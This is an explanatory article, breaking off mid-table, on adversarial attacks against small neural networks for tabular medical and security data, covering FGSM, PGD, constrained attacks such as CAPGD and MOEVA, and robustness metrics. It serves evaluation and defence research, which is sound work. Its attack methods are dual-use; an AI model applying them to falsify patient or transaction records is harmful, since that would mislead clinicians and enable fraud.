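# Adversarial robustness of neural networks on low-dimensional tabular data and its accuracy cost

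## What does an adversarial attack on a small tabular network look like?

A neural network is a statistical model that learns a rule from examples by adjusting numerical weights. In medicine, some networks read a short row of numbers about one patient, such as age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values, and return a class ("ill" or "healthy") or a risk. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to those numbers, chosen to change the model's answer even though the patient's condition is the same. Researchers first studied these attacks on images, where changes too faint to see can turn a correct label into a confident wrong one. Work on tables came later and remains scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic literature search that found 53 studies introducing or applying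 attacks on tabular models.

### The network

Each column of the table is a feature. Features come in different units (years, mmol/L, beats per minute), so developers usually standardise them first by subtracting the column's training mean from each value and dividing the result by the column's training standard deviation. A standardised value of 1 is one standard deviation above the training mean, whatever the original unit.

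The row then passes through one or more hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer computes one more weighted sum, the score s. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, so a threshold of 0 on the score is a threshold of 50% on the risk. Training lowers a loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class. With the classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the usual loss is

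L = log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ).

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) trained a typical small tabular network. It has five standardised inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units, and two outputs whose difference serves as the score. The network has 2,530 weights and constants in total, which is tiny by current standards.

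"Low-dimensional" here means tables with about 5 to a few dozen features. One example is the diabetes table on the *Toy datasets* page of the manual for scikit-learn, a Python library. It has ten variables for each of 442 patients, including body mass index, blood pressure and six serum measurements. The intensive-care dataset in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) falls outside the range because it has 186 features. Images do too, since even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.

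### The Wisconsin data

Papers on this topic often use the *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* dataset (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995), which describes 569 breast masses, 357 benign and 212 malignant. A surgeon drew cells from each mass with a fine needle, and a program measured ten properties of the cell nuclei in a microscope image, including radius, texture, area and smoothness. The dataset records the mean, the standard error and a "worst" value (the mean of the three largest) for each property, which gives 30 features.

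The task is easy. Answering "benign" every time scores 63%. A single plane using all 30 features separates the two classes perfectly, and Wolberg and colleagues estimated 97.5% accuracy for a plane using just three. The scikit-learn manual entry *sklearn.datasets.load_breast_cancer* describes the data as "a classic and very easy binary classification dataset". A typical test set, a quarter of the cases, has only 142 rows, so one patient moves the accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. A difference of a point or two between a defended and an undefended model therefore means very little.

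The dataset also has a narrow origin. *Computerized Diagnosis of Breast Fine-Needle Aspirates* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1997) explains that an operator traced the nuclei with a mouse, most samples came from masses that a doctor could feel, and one investigator at one institution had validated the system. The features are measurements from an image, and many depend on one another. For example, compactness is the squared perimeter divided by the area, minus 1. An attack that changes all 30 numbers independently will often break such a feature constraint and produce a row that no real nucleus could.

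### Budgets and attackers

An attacker with no limits could replace one patient's row with another's. Studies therefore limit the size of the attacker's change, δ, to a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). They state the scale and norm used to measure the change, and most use one of two norms.

- The infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|. Every feature may move by up to ε at the same time, so the permitted rows fill a box around the original.
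- The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The permitted rows fill a ball, and a large move in one feature leaves less for the others.

The same budget ε allows larger perturbations under the L∞ norm than under the L2 norm. With d features, a corner of the L∞ box lies a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre, which is about 5.5ε for the 30 features of the Wisconsin table. The size of the budget also depends on how the features are scaled. A budget of 0.3 standard deviations differs from 0.3 of a feature's full range, so a result that omits the scale is nearly useless.

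*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which maximize the loss while keeping the change to the input within a fixed limit ε, from unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit rows and observe the model's answers, or train a substitute model and hope that rows that fool it also fool the target. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge of the model. Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker because that is the worst case.

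### FGSM and PGD

The simplest white-box attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. It then moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

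x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Under the infinity norm, only the sign of the gradient matters, because moving one feature by the full ε does not limit how far the others can move. Under the Euclidean norm, the best single step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε, so the most influential features change the most.

One step is enough if the loss keeps rising in the same direction across the whole box. In a ReLU network it may not. Such a network consists of linear pieces, and whenever a hidden unit switches on or off along the way, the effective weights change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of size α and looks again after each:

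xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Π projects the input back into the permitted region. For a box, this only requires setting any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit it crossed.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, T.
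5. Restart from several other random points and keep the row with the highest loss.

Restarting an attack from different random points guards against a run that gets stuck. On image networks, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This pattern was observed in image models and is not guaranteed to hold for a given small network trained on tabular data.

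### An example with three weights

Take a model with no hidden layer at all, which is ordinary logistic regression, on three standardised features with weights (1.2, −0.8, 0.5). A patient who is in fact ill gets a score of 1.0, or a predicted risk of 73%. The attacker wants the score below zero. The first and third features have positive weights, so they should go down; the second should go up. With δ = (−ε, +ε, −ε) the score changes by

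−ε × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5) = −2.5ε.

No other change within the box shifts the score further toward the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the worst change in a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that FGSM finds it exactly for logistic regression. Here the worst change is 2.5ε, so the class flips once 2.5ε exceeds 1.0, or ε exceeds 0.4.

PGD arrives at the same corner by a longer road. Let ε = 0.45, with five steps of α = 2ε/5 = 0.18, the step-size rule Scholten uses, and a random start at offsets (0.20, −0.10, 0.30) from the patient's true values. The first feature moves to 0.02, −0.16 and −0.34; the fourth step would take it to −0.52, and the projection returns it to −0.45. The other two features reach their limits by the fifth step. The score is now 1.0 − 1.125 = −0.125, and the model calls the patient healthy. (The rule for α lets five steps cross the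 whole width of the box, so a bad starting point does no harm here.)

Whether a small change flips the class depends mostly on its direction. If each feature moved up or down by 0.45 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would flip the class. An attacker limited to the first feature would have to move it by 0.83 standard deviations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the safe distance for a linear classifier under the Euclidean norm as the absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that is 1.0/1.53, or about 0.66, and the shortest move to the boundary is roughly (−0.52, +0.34, −0.21).

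The change needed to flip a prediction also depends on the threshold. If a hospital flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, the cutoff would be a score of −1.39, and the same patient would stay flagged under any change of up to about 0.95 per feature.

For a network with hidden layers, the same calculation is exact if no ReLU unit switches on or off anywhere in the box, because the network is linear there and its gradient gives the weights. Otherwise it is only an approximation.

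### Would a clinician notice 0.4 standard deviations?

The same ε can be unnoticeable in one column and alarming in another. Suppose ε is 0.4 standard deviations, and potassium has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L in the training data. The attack can then move potassium by 0.2 mmol/L, for example from 4.1 to 4.3, and both values are unremarkable. If creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has a standard deviation of 1.0 mg/dL because the hospital treats many people with kidney failure, the same ε can move a patient from 0.9 to 1.3. A rise of 0.3 within 48 hours is already a standard criterion for acute kidney injury. These standard deviations are illustrative, but real columns differ in the same way.

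Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, that a model should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of the measurement. Their best-known image attack met this standard because its ε matched the smallest step of an 8-bit pixel. The potassium change does not meet it, since a laboratory that reports one decimal place would record the change as two full steps. A model may reasonably respond a little to such a change, but it is less clear that the change should reverse a diagnosis.

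He et al. argue that people can easily spot any altered value in a table, which makes an invisible attack harder to define for tables than for images. This seems right for a reader who has the original row to compare. A clinician who sees just the altered row can only judge whether the numbers look plausible together, which is closer to the test Dyrmishi et al. propose.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

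Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In Scholten's Wisconsin experiment, logistic regression classified 137 of 142 test cases correctly, a clean accuracy of 96.5%. PGD under the infinity norm, with 20 steps and 10 restarts, made the model misclassify 39 of those 137 at ε = 0.25, 94 at 0.5, 122 at 0.75 and 133 at 1.0. Robust accuracy therefore fell to 69%, 30%, 11% and 3%.

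True robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right and that no permitted change can flip. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) sets out the corresponding error, which is the ordinary error plus the share of correct cases close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push across. For logistic regression at ε = 0.25, 5 cases are misclassified and another 39 can be pushed across, together 31% of the test set. This count is exact because the worst change to a linear model's input is known.

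For other models, an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it may search badly and miss a change that would fool the model. Scholten also attacked TabPFN, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables. Direct PGD at ε = 0.25 flipped only 12 of its 139 correct cases, for an apparent robust accuracy of 89%. But TabPFN misclassified 37 of the 39 altered rows that had fooled logistic regression. At most three of those 37 can be patients it had already misclassified before the alteration, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is no higher than 74%.

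Certified accuracy approaches the true figure from below. It is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the class. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain why it can fall short. Fast proof methods reason about a region somewhat larger than the set of outputs the network can really produce, so they fail to certify some cases that are in fact safe. Hence

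certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy,

where all the figures refer to the same model, test cases and budget, and the attacker is free to leave a row alone. An exact method closes the gap, given enough time. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of test images and a proof of safety for every other one.

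### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training replaces or supplements the training rows with attacked versions, which the developer regenerates as the weights change. Input preprocessing alters each row before it reaches the network, such as by rounding its values, much as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) does with the colour depth of images. Certified methods compute a bound on the worst output that any permitted change could cause, and certified training adjusts the weights to improve that bound.

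## Are networks with few inputs easier or harder to attack?

Most of what researchers know about these attacks and defences comes from images, where a network takes thousands of numbers as input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, while a row of the Wisconsin table has 30. By a simple argument, the table should be about ten times safer at the same attack budget, but researchers tend to use far larger budgets on tables than on images.

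### The square-root argument

For a linear score, the worst shift under the infinity norm is, as before, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. To compare models with different numbers of inputs, d, give every weight the same size and fix the Euclidean length of the weight vector at 1. Each weight then has size 1/√d, and the worst-case shift is

ε × d × (1/√d) = ε√d.

If a patient's score lies 1 unit from the threshold, the attacker needs ε = 1/√d to reach it by changing all d features. An attacker who can change only one feature needs ε = √d, because that feature's weight is 1/√d.

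| Number of inputs | Change needed in each feature if all move | Change needed if only one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 55 |

With thousands of inputs, an attacker can alter the output by changing each input too little to notice. Random noise does not have this effect. When every feature moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the output is ε regardless of the number of features.

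The last column shows the opposite trend because each value in a narrow table has more influence on the decision. An error of 2.8 standard deviations in one of eight features is large but possible, for example from a mistyped laboratory result, whereas no pixel can change by 55 standard deviations.

Under the Euclidean norm, the attacker must move the input a distance of 1 in every row of the table, so the growth with d is specific to the box.

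This calculation assumes that the weights are equal and that the margin stays at 1 as features are added. Equal weights are the worst case for a given Euclidean length; if one feature carried all the weight, d would have no effect. If the margin instead grows because every feature is equally informative, a typical ill patient lies m above the midpoint between the classes in each column. That patient's score is m√d, which grows as fast as the largest change an attacker can make to it, so the class flips at ε = m for any number of features. Extra inputs therefore reduce robustness when they add less to the margin than to the attack, as columns with little diagnostic information do.

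### From one unit to a whole network

Goodfellow and colleagues had expected vulnerability to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to √d by accounting for how developers initialise a network. Before training, developers usually draw the weights at random with a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. The typical weight therefore shrinks as 1/√n, but an attack combines the effects of n weights, so its total effect grows as √n.

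Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for a whole ReLU network. The gradient of each output with respect to a single input shrinks as 1/√d, and the sum of the absolute gradients over all inputs, which determines how much damage a small infinity-norm attack does, grows as √d. Depth and width don't affect this scaling, because the smaller weights in a wider or deeper network exactly offset its larger number of paths from input to output.

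The proof assumes that each ReLU layer switches off half of its units regardless of the weights, and that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the variance given above. At standard initialisation, the weights meet these conditions and the ReLU assumption is a good approximation. Training then breaks the conditions because it fits the weights to the data. The theorem also treats the loss as linear within the budget, which is a safer assumption for the tiny budgets of image attacks than for the large ones common on tabular data.

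Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the effect of input size persists after training, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. The largest version has 64 times as many inputs but no new information. After training, the summed gradients still grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability rose with them, while clean accuracy was the same at every size. Training on PGD-attacked images reduced this growth, and strong enough adversarial training eliminated it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

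The growth in vulnerability is avoidable, at least when the extra inputs are copies. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would be exactly as robust as one that read the original picture, but ordinary training does not tend to produce such a network. Discarding inputs is a cruder remedy, and on about 80,000 real photographs, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on shrunken copies. The same caution probably applies to deleting columns from a table to make a model more robust.

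### Two larger tests, both on images

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoided copied pixels by starting from large pictures and shrinking them to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them. For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures under four regimes (no defence, adversarial training and two kinds of input cleaning), for a total of 192 networks. They measured the mean squared change per input at which PGD could fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

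For the most robust network at each size, this threshold fell about sixfold on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels. But the measure is an average over inputs, and the largest pictures have 39 times as many inputs as the smallest. Converted to total Euclidean distance, the change needed rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 on food and from 0.9 to 1.2 on the AI-generated pictures. Larger images were easier to fool only in the sense that the change to each pixel was smaller. (Some undefended networks did worse than that. For one on the AI-generated pictures the threshold fell about 130-fold, so even the total distance shrank.)

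Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle why attacks became easier as inputs were added. Some theorems show that high-dimensional geometry alone can produce adversarial examples, because nearly every point lies close to a boundary if each class spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. The team's estimates suggest that real image classes don't meet this condition, since the share of the space they occupy shrinks at least exponentially as inputs are added. The reason could lie in the data, the networks or both.

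In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) instead kept each network fixed and let PGD change only k of its d inputs, drawn at random for each image. The three networks classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and full-size photographs with 150,528 inputs. Under the infinity norm, success depended almost entirely on ε·k/d, where ε is the attack budget, so an attacker who could change half as many inputs needed twice the budget for the same success rate. Under the Euclidean norm, it depended on ε·√(k/d). Success dropped markedly only when k/d fell below about 10%.

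A linear score gives the same rule, because k random features carry on average k/d of the summed weights. By this rule, an attacker who controls 3 of 30 laboratory values would need ten times the budget of one who controls all 30. But the rule averages over random choices of features, and a real attacker would choose those with the largest weights. In the earlier example with three weights, the rule gives ε = 1.2 for an attacker limited to one feature, but an attack on the most heavily weighted feature needed only 0.83. The rule also doesn't describe a model trained on only three features, because training would give them larger weights.

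Both studies used only images, as did the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. The smallest input was a 784-pixel image of a digit, so applying their results to 8 or 30 features is extrapolation, although Scholten did find that TabPFN became more vulnerable to PGD as synthetic tables grew from 5 to 25 features. The trend may also reverse for very small inputs. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized three sets of small images and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew. However, under all but one of their attacks, robustness was also worse at the smallest sizes. Clean accuracy fell there too, and they suspect overfitting.

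### What is different about a table

The number of columns overstates how many separate things a table measures. In the Wisconsin data, radius, perimeter and area all describe the size of a nucleus. If a model gives all three positive weights, an attacker can raise them together so that their effects add up, and the altered row will look like a slightly larger nucleus. If the weights have opposite signs, PGD will raise one feature and lower another, which breaks the correlation between them. On a particle-physics table with 28 numerical features, He and colleagues found that infinity-norm attacks on most models turned essentially every row into an outlier when the outlier test accounted for correlations between features.

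Even for images, robustness seems to depend on what a network does with its inputs as well as how many it has. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares published classifiers of full-size photographs. In those with higher robust accuracy, the region of inputs assigned to a class tends to extend in fewer directions. This is a correlation across a handful of models.

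Small samples make networks trained on tables easier to attack. He et al. trained on 398 rows of the Wisconsin data. A plane can separate the two classes perfectly, so many slightly different planes can too, and the rows do little to determine which one training finds. Radius and perimeter almost always rise and fall together, so the data hardly constrain how the model should respond when one rises and the other falls. The decision boundary may lie very close to real patients in that direction.

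More data would eventually improve robustness, but perhaps not soon. Sun and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the gap between the boundary a network learns and the one it would learn from unlimited data. As they added training images, robustness first fell and then rose, on some datasets only after they had added many artificially generated images. A hospital that goes from 400 rows to 800 might improve clean accuracy without gaining any robustness.

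On real tables, the number of features is a poor guide to robustness. In *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on neural networks for tables, one undefended network on a credit table with 28 features had a clean accuracy of 68.3% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. A different architecture on the same table had a clean accuracy of 66.4% and a robust accuracy of 53.6%. The benchmark's malware table has 24,222 features, and networks trained on it withstood the attacks without any defence. The tables differ in many other ways, including the constraints that valid rows must obey, so the comparison doesn't refute the square-root argument. But it suggests that other factors can easily outweigh the number of features.

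### Why pixel budgets and table budgets don't compare

He and colleagues rescaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and tried budgets from 0.01 to 1. For FGSM and PGD, attack success most often stopped rising at a budget of 0.3. One of the image budgets Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used was 0.005 of the pixel range, 60 times smaller. Going from 3,072 inputs to 30 reduces the attacker's reach only about tenfold, so on these numbers the larger budget more than cancels the advantage of having few inputs.

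The factor of 60 is unreliable. All pixels share one scale with known limits, and in CIFAR-10 the full range is about five standard deviations. The range of a laboratory value, however, depends on the most extreme patient in the dataset. If a column spans 6 standard deviations, a budget of 0.3 of the range is 1.8 standard deviations. If one very sick patient stretches the range to 12 standard deviations, the same budget becomes 3.6 for every patient. Standardised features are less sensitive to a single patient, but their scale still depends on which patients the hospital treats.

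The equal-weight model offers a rough common measure, which is ε in standard deviations multiplied by √d:

| Setting | ε in standard deviations | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Image, 3,072 inputs, 0.005 of the range | 0.025 | 1.4 |
| Table, 30 features, standardised budget of 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Table, 30 features, 0.3 of a range spanning 6 standard deviations | 1.8 | 9.9 |

By this measure, the smallest budget in Scholten's Wisconsin attacks is about as damaging as an invisible change to a small image, even though it is ten times larger per input. The calculation assumes equal weights and similar margins in both models, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Moving all 30 measurements by 1.8 standard deviations, as in the last row, could turn a typical benign mass into one a pathologist would call malignant, in which case a model would be right to change its answer.

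### How much protection few inputs give

Having few inputs protects a network against the attack best known from image classifiers, in which thousands of negligible changes add up. If an attacker could move each of 30 features by only 0.025 standard deviations, the score would shift by about 0.14, and only patients already near the threshold would change class.

The protection no longer holds for changes that are still clinically ordinary. If systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, a budget of 0.25 allows a change of 5 mmHg, well within the normal variation between two readings. At that budget, logistic regression had already lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on the Wisconsin data. Exact proofs of robustness take less computation when there are few inputs, but they only measure the weakness and don't reduce it. A model with eight inputs is also likely to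 be more vulnerable to a single wrong value, whether mistyped or falsified, than one with thousands.

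## How should robustness on tabular data be measured?

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far come from attacks designed for images. FGSM and PGD treat every column as a continuous number that can move freely in either direction. This suits pixels, because any grid of valid brightness values is still a picture. In a table of patient records, though, many combinations of values could not belong to a real patient. Measured robustness on tabular data therefore depends on which altered rows the attack is allowed to produce and how well it searches among them.

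### An impossible patient

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort feature constraints into four types. Some features cannot change, some have an upper or lower limit, some take only whole numbers or categories, and some depend on other features. The example below starts with a valid row for an invented hospital patient. FGSM then moves every column by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), which breaks all four types of constraint.

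| Feature | SD | Recorded | After FGSM | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, years | 16 | 67 | 75 | The date of birth is fixed |
| Female (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Neither category |
| Previous admissions | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 | Not a whole number, and below zero |
| Oxygen saturation, % | 4 | 99 | 101 | Above 100% |
| Lowest heart rate | 14 | 70 | 77 | Above the mean and the highest |
| Mean heart rate | 14 | 74 | 67 | Below the lowest |
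| Highest heart rate | 16 | 80 | 72 | Below the lowest |
| Highest minus lowest | 10 | 10 | 15 | 72 − 77 is −5 |

An evaluator who counts this row as a successful attack makes the model look too fragile, since a basic input check would reject the row. Recording a failed attack can make the model look too robust, because the model may misclassify a possible row that FGSM didn't search for. Setting the sex column back to 1 and the admissions back to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because it undoes part of the attack and the corrected row may no longer fool the model.

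### Attacks that respect constraints

Simonetto and colleagues built CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) to search among possible rows. It takes gradient steps on the usual loss minus a penalty for each broken constraint. For the rule that the lowest heart rate cannot exceed the mean, the penalty could be max(0, lowest − mean), which is 0 for the recorded row and 10 for the altered one. The gradient steps then move the two values back into order while moving the row toward the wrong class.

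Penalties rarely make an equation hold exactly, so CAPGD also has a repair step. After each move, it recalculates any feature that the others determine. In the example, the repair would replace the heart-rate difference of 15 with −5. The new value agrees with the other columns but is still impossible, so the penalties are still needed to push the attack toward possible values.

CAPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, and the attack runs from both the original row and a random row nearby. An older version, CPGD, shrank its steps on a fixed schedule and lacked the repair step. Across all the models and datasets, CPGD fooled the models in 132 cases, while CAPGD fooled them in all of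 those and 6,597 more.

MOEVA, the second attack, needs no gradients. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, describes it as a search with three objectives: a prediction close to the wrong class, a short distance to the original row, and no broken constraints. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered rows, recombines and randomly mutates them, and retains the best. It can change categorical and integer values directly, but it is much slower than CAPGD, taking 48 to 165 seconds per experiment compared with 1 to 9.

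CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD first, then tries MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD fails. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the networks that Simonetto and colleagues attacked, with changes to each input limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. TabTransformer, VIME, TabNet and RLN are published network designs for tabular data.

| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
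|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

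The attacks targeted only cases from the class that matters most, such as patients who died, so the figures are sensitivities. On the intensive-care data, TabNet correctly flagged 79.7% of the patients who died before the attack and 5.3% under CAA. An altered row that broke a constraint counted as a failed attack.

CAA gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. Neither of its parts, CAPGD and MOEVA, would have been enough alone. On the botnet data, which has 360 constraints, CAPGD changed no predictions, while MOEVA succeeded against TabNet every time. RLN's 94.0% in the last row overstates its robustness. It fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds to 200, and to zero with 1,000 rounds. Two other designs withstood the longer search.

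### The same attack with and without constraints

Requiring attacks to produce valid data can, by itself, greatly reduce their measured success rate. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked CatBoost, a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, on four features of network traffic. They used HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. Without constraints, it changed 81.8% of the predictions on 1,000 test rows, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that may hold only 0 or 1. With a correction that rounded the whole-number feature and left one active category per feature, the rate fell to 42.9%. For a related method, Boundary Attack, it fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

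The 42.9% figure is probably too low, because the correction was applied after the attack had finished and may have undone changes that a constrained search would have replaced with valid ones. A2PM, which has the constraints built in, changed 89.2% of the predictions, more than HopSkipJump did without constraints. The constraints weakened the general-purpose attacks but did not make the model safer.

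Silva and colleagues also multiply each rate by a discount that grows with the distance between the original and altered rows. The discount reduces the unconstrained 81.8% to 0.12%, so the 0.12% is not the share of rows that a realistic attack would fool. Their worst-case robustness score, out of 100, was 73 with only the unconstrained attacks and 13 with the constrained ones. A developer who ran only the unconstrained attacks would have concluded that the model was robust. None of the constraints in this test linked one feature to another, as the heart-rate rules do.

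### Cost and gain instead of distance

All these methods still limit or score the attacker by distance. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue that distance is the wrong limit for tables. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 has made a conspicuous change, but that doesn't matter if the payment goes through. There is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but switching can be measured by its price.

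They therefore give each change a cost, which may differ between raising and lowering a feature, and add the costs up. A cost-bounded attacker can spend at most a fixed amount on each case. A utility-bounded attacker instead requires a profit of at least τ:

gain − cost ≥ τ.

If the gain is fixed for each case, this is equivalent to giving each case its own budget, equal to the gain minus τ. An attacker willing to break even (τ = 0) would spend up to $2,000 to get a $2,000 payment through, but only up to $200 for a $200 payment.

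The attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the model's score most per dollar spent. On a dataset of about 600,000 card transactions, the attacker could alter the card type, email domain and device type. With an unlimited budget, the attack fooled a TabNet model on close to 100% of test cases, and successful attacks earned about $125 on average.

Kireev and colleagues also propose a useful baseline, a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. The attack cannot affect this model, so a defence is only worth having if it is more accurate than the baseline. On the card data, the baseline scored 68.5% and an ordinary model scored 75.5%, which leaves some room for a better defence. There was almost no room on a dataset of Twitter accounts, where the baseline scored 77.3% and the ordinary model 77.5%.

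The approach's two main weaknesses are that the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs and gains, and that the experiments treat the changeable features as independent. A wrong guess about the attacker's aim can leave the model vulnerable. On home-loan data, training against a fixed spending limit gave little protection from an attacker who spent in proportion to the gain.

In medicine, limiting changes to each feature by how hard it is to alter makes sense when someone stands to benefit from the change. A patient can easily overstate pain but can hardly alter a laboratory's potassium result. If the concern is measurement error, the limit for each feature should instead come from the known error of that measurement.

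### How conspicuous is the altered row?

TabAttackBench (He et al.) scores attacks on how often they succeed and how conspicuous their changes are. It uses four measures of conspicuousness, and a lower score on each means a less conspicuous change.

- Proximity is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered rows.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as larger when it goes against the correlations in the data. Rows beyond a cut-off count as outliers.
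- Sensitivity adds up the changes after dividing each by its feature's standard deviation, so a change to a column that barely varies counts for more.

These measures can reveal a faulty attack. One census dataset in the benchmark encodes eight categorical features as 99 columns of zeros and ones, one per category. Switching a category changes two columns, so a valid row can differ from the original in at most 16 columns. PGD changed about half of the 99, so the typical altered row was impossible.

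Proximity raises a similar doubt about the Wisconsin results. With 30 features and a budget of 0.3 per feature, the largest possible Euclidean distance is 0.3 × √30, or 1.64. But He and colleagues report a distance of 2.11 for PGD on one network, so the attack either had a larger budget than stated or left the permitted box.

A row can score low on all four measures and still be impossible. If an attack raises only the lowest heart rate in the invented row, from 70 to 75, it changes one feature by about a third of a standard deviation. The row is then impossible because its lowest heart rate is above its mean of 74.

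### Weak attacks flatter a model

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack missed adversarial inputs that exist. One cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are too uninformative to guide gradient-based attacks.

Decision trees are an extreme example, because their output is flat between the values at which they split. A network that rounds its inputs has similar flat stretches. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked XGBoost, a model made of many small trees, on a phishing dataset with 48 features. The ZOO attack estimates gradients by nudging each feature and observing the output. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy was 98.0% under ZOO and 98.1% with no attack. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps made no difference. Square Attack, which tries random changes and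 keeps those that help, brought the average down to 36.2%.

A badly chosen step size can also make an attack fail. In the same study, PGD did less damage than FGSM to a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which is odd because PGD refines FGSM. The data had 43 standardised features of network traffic, and PGD always took ten steps.

| Attack | Step size | Furthest ten steps can move a feature | Accuracy averaged over budgets up to 0.30 |
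|---|---|---|---|
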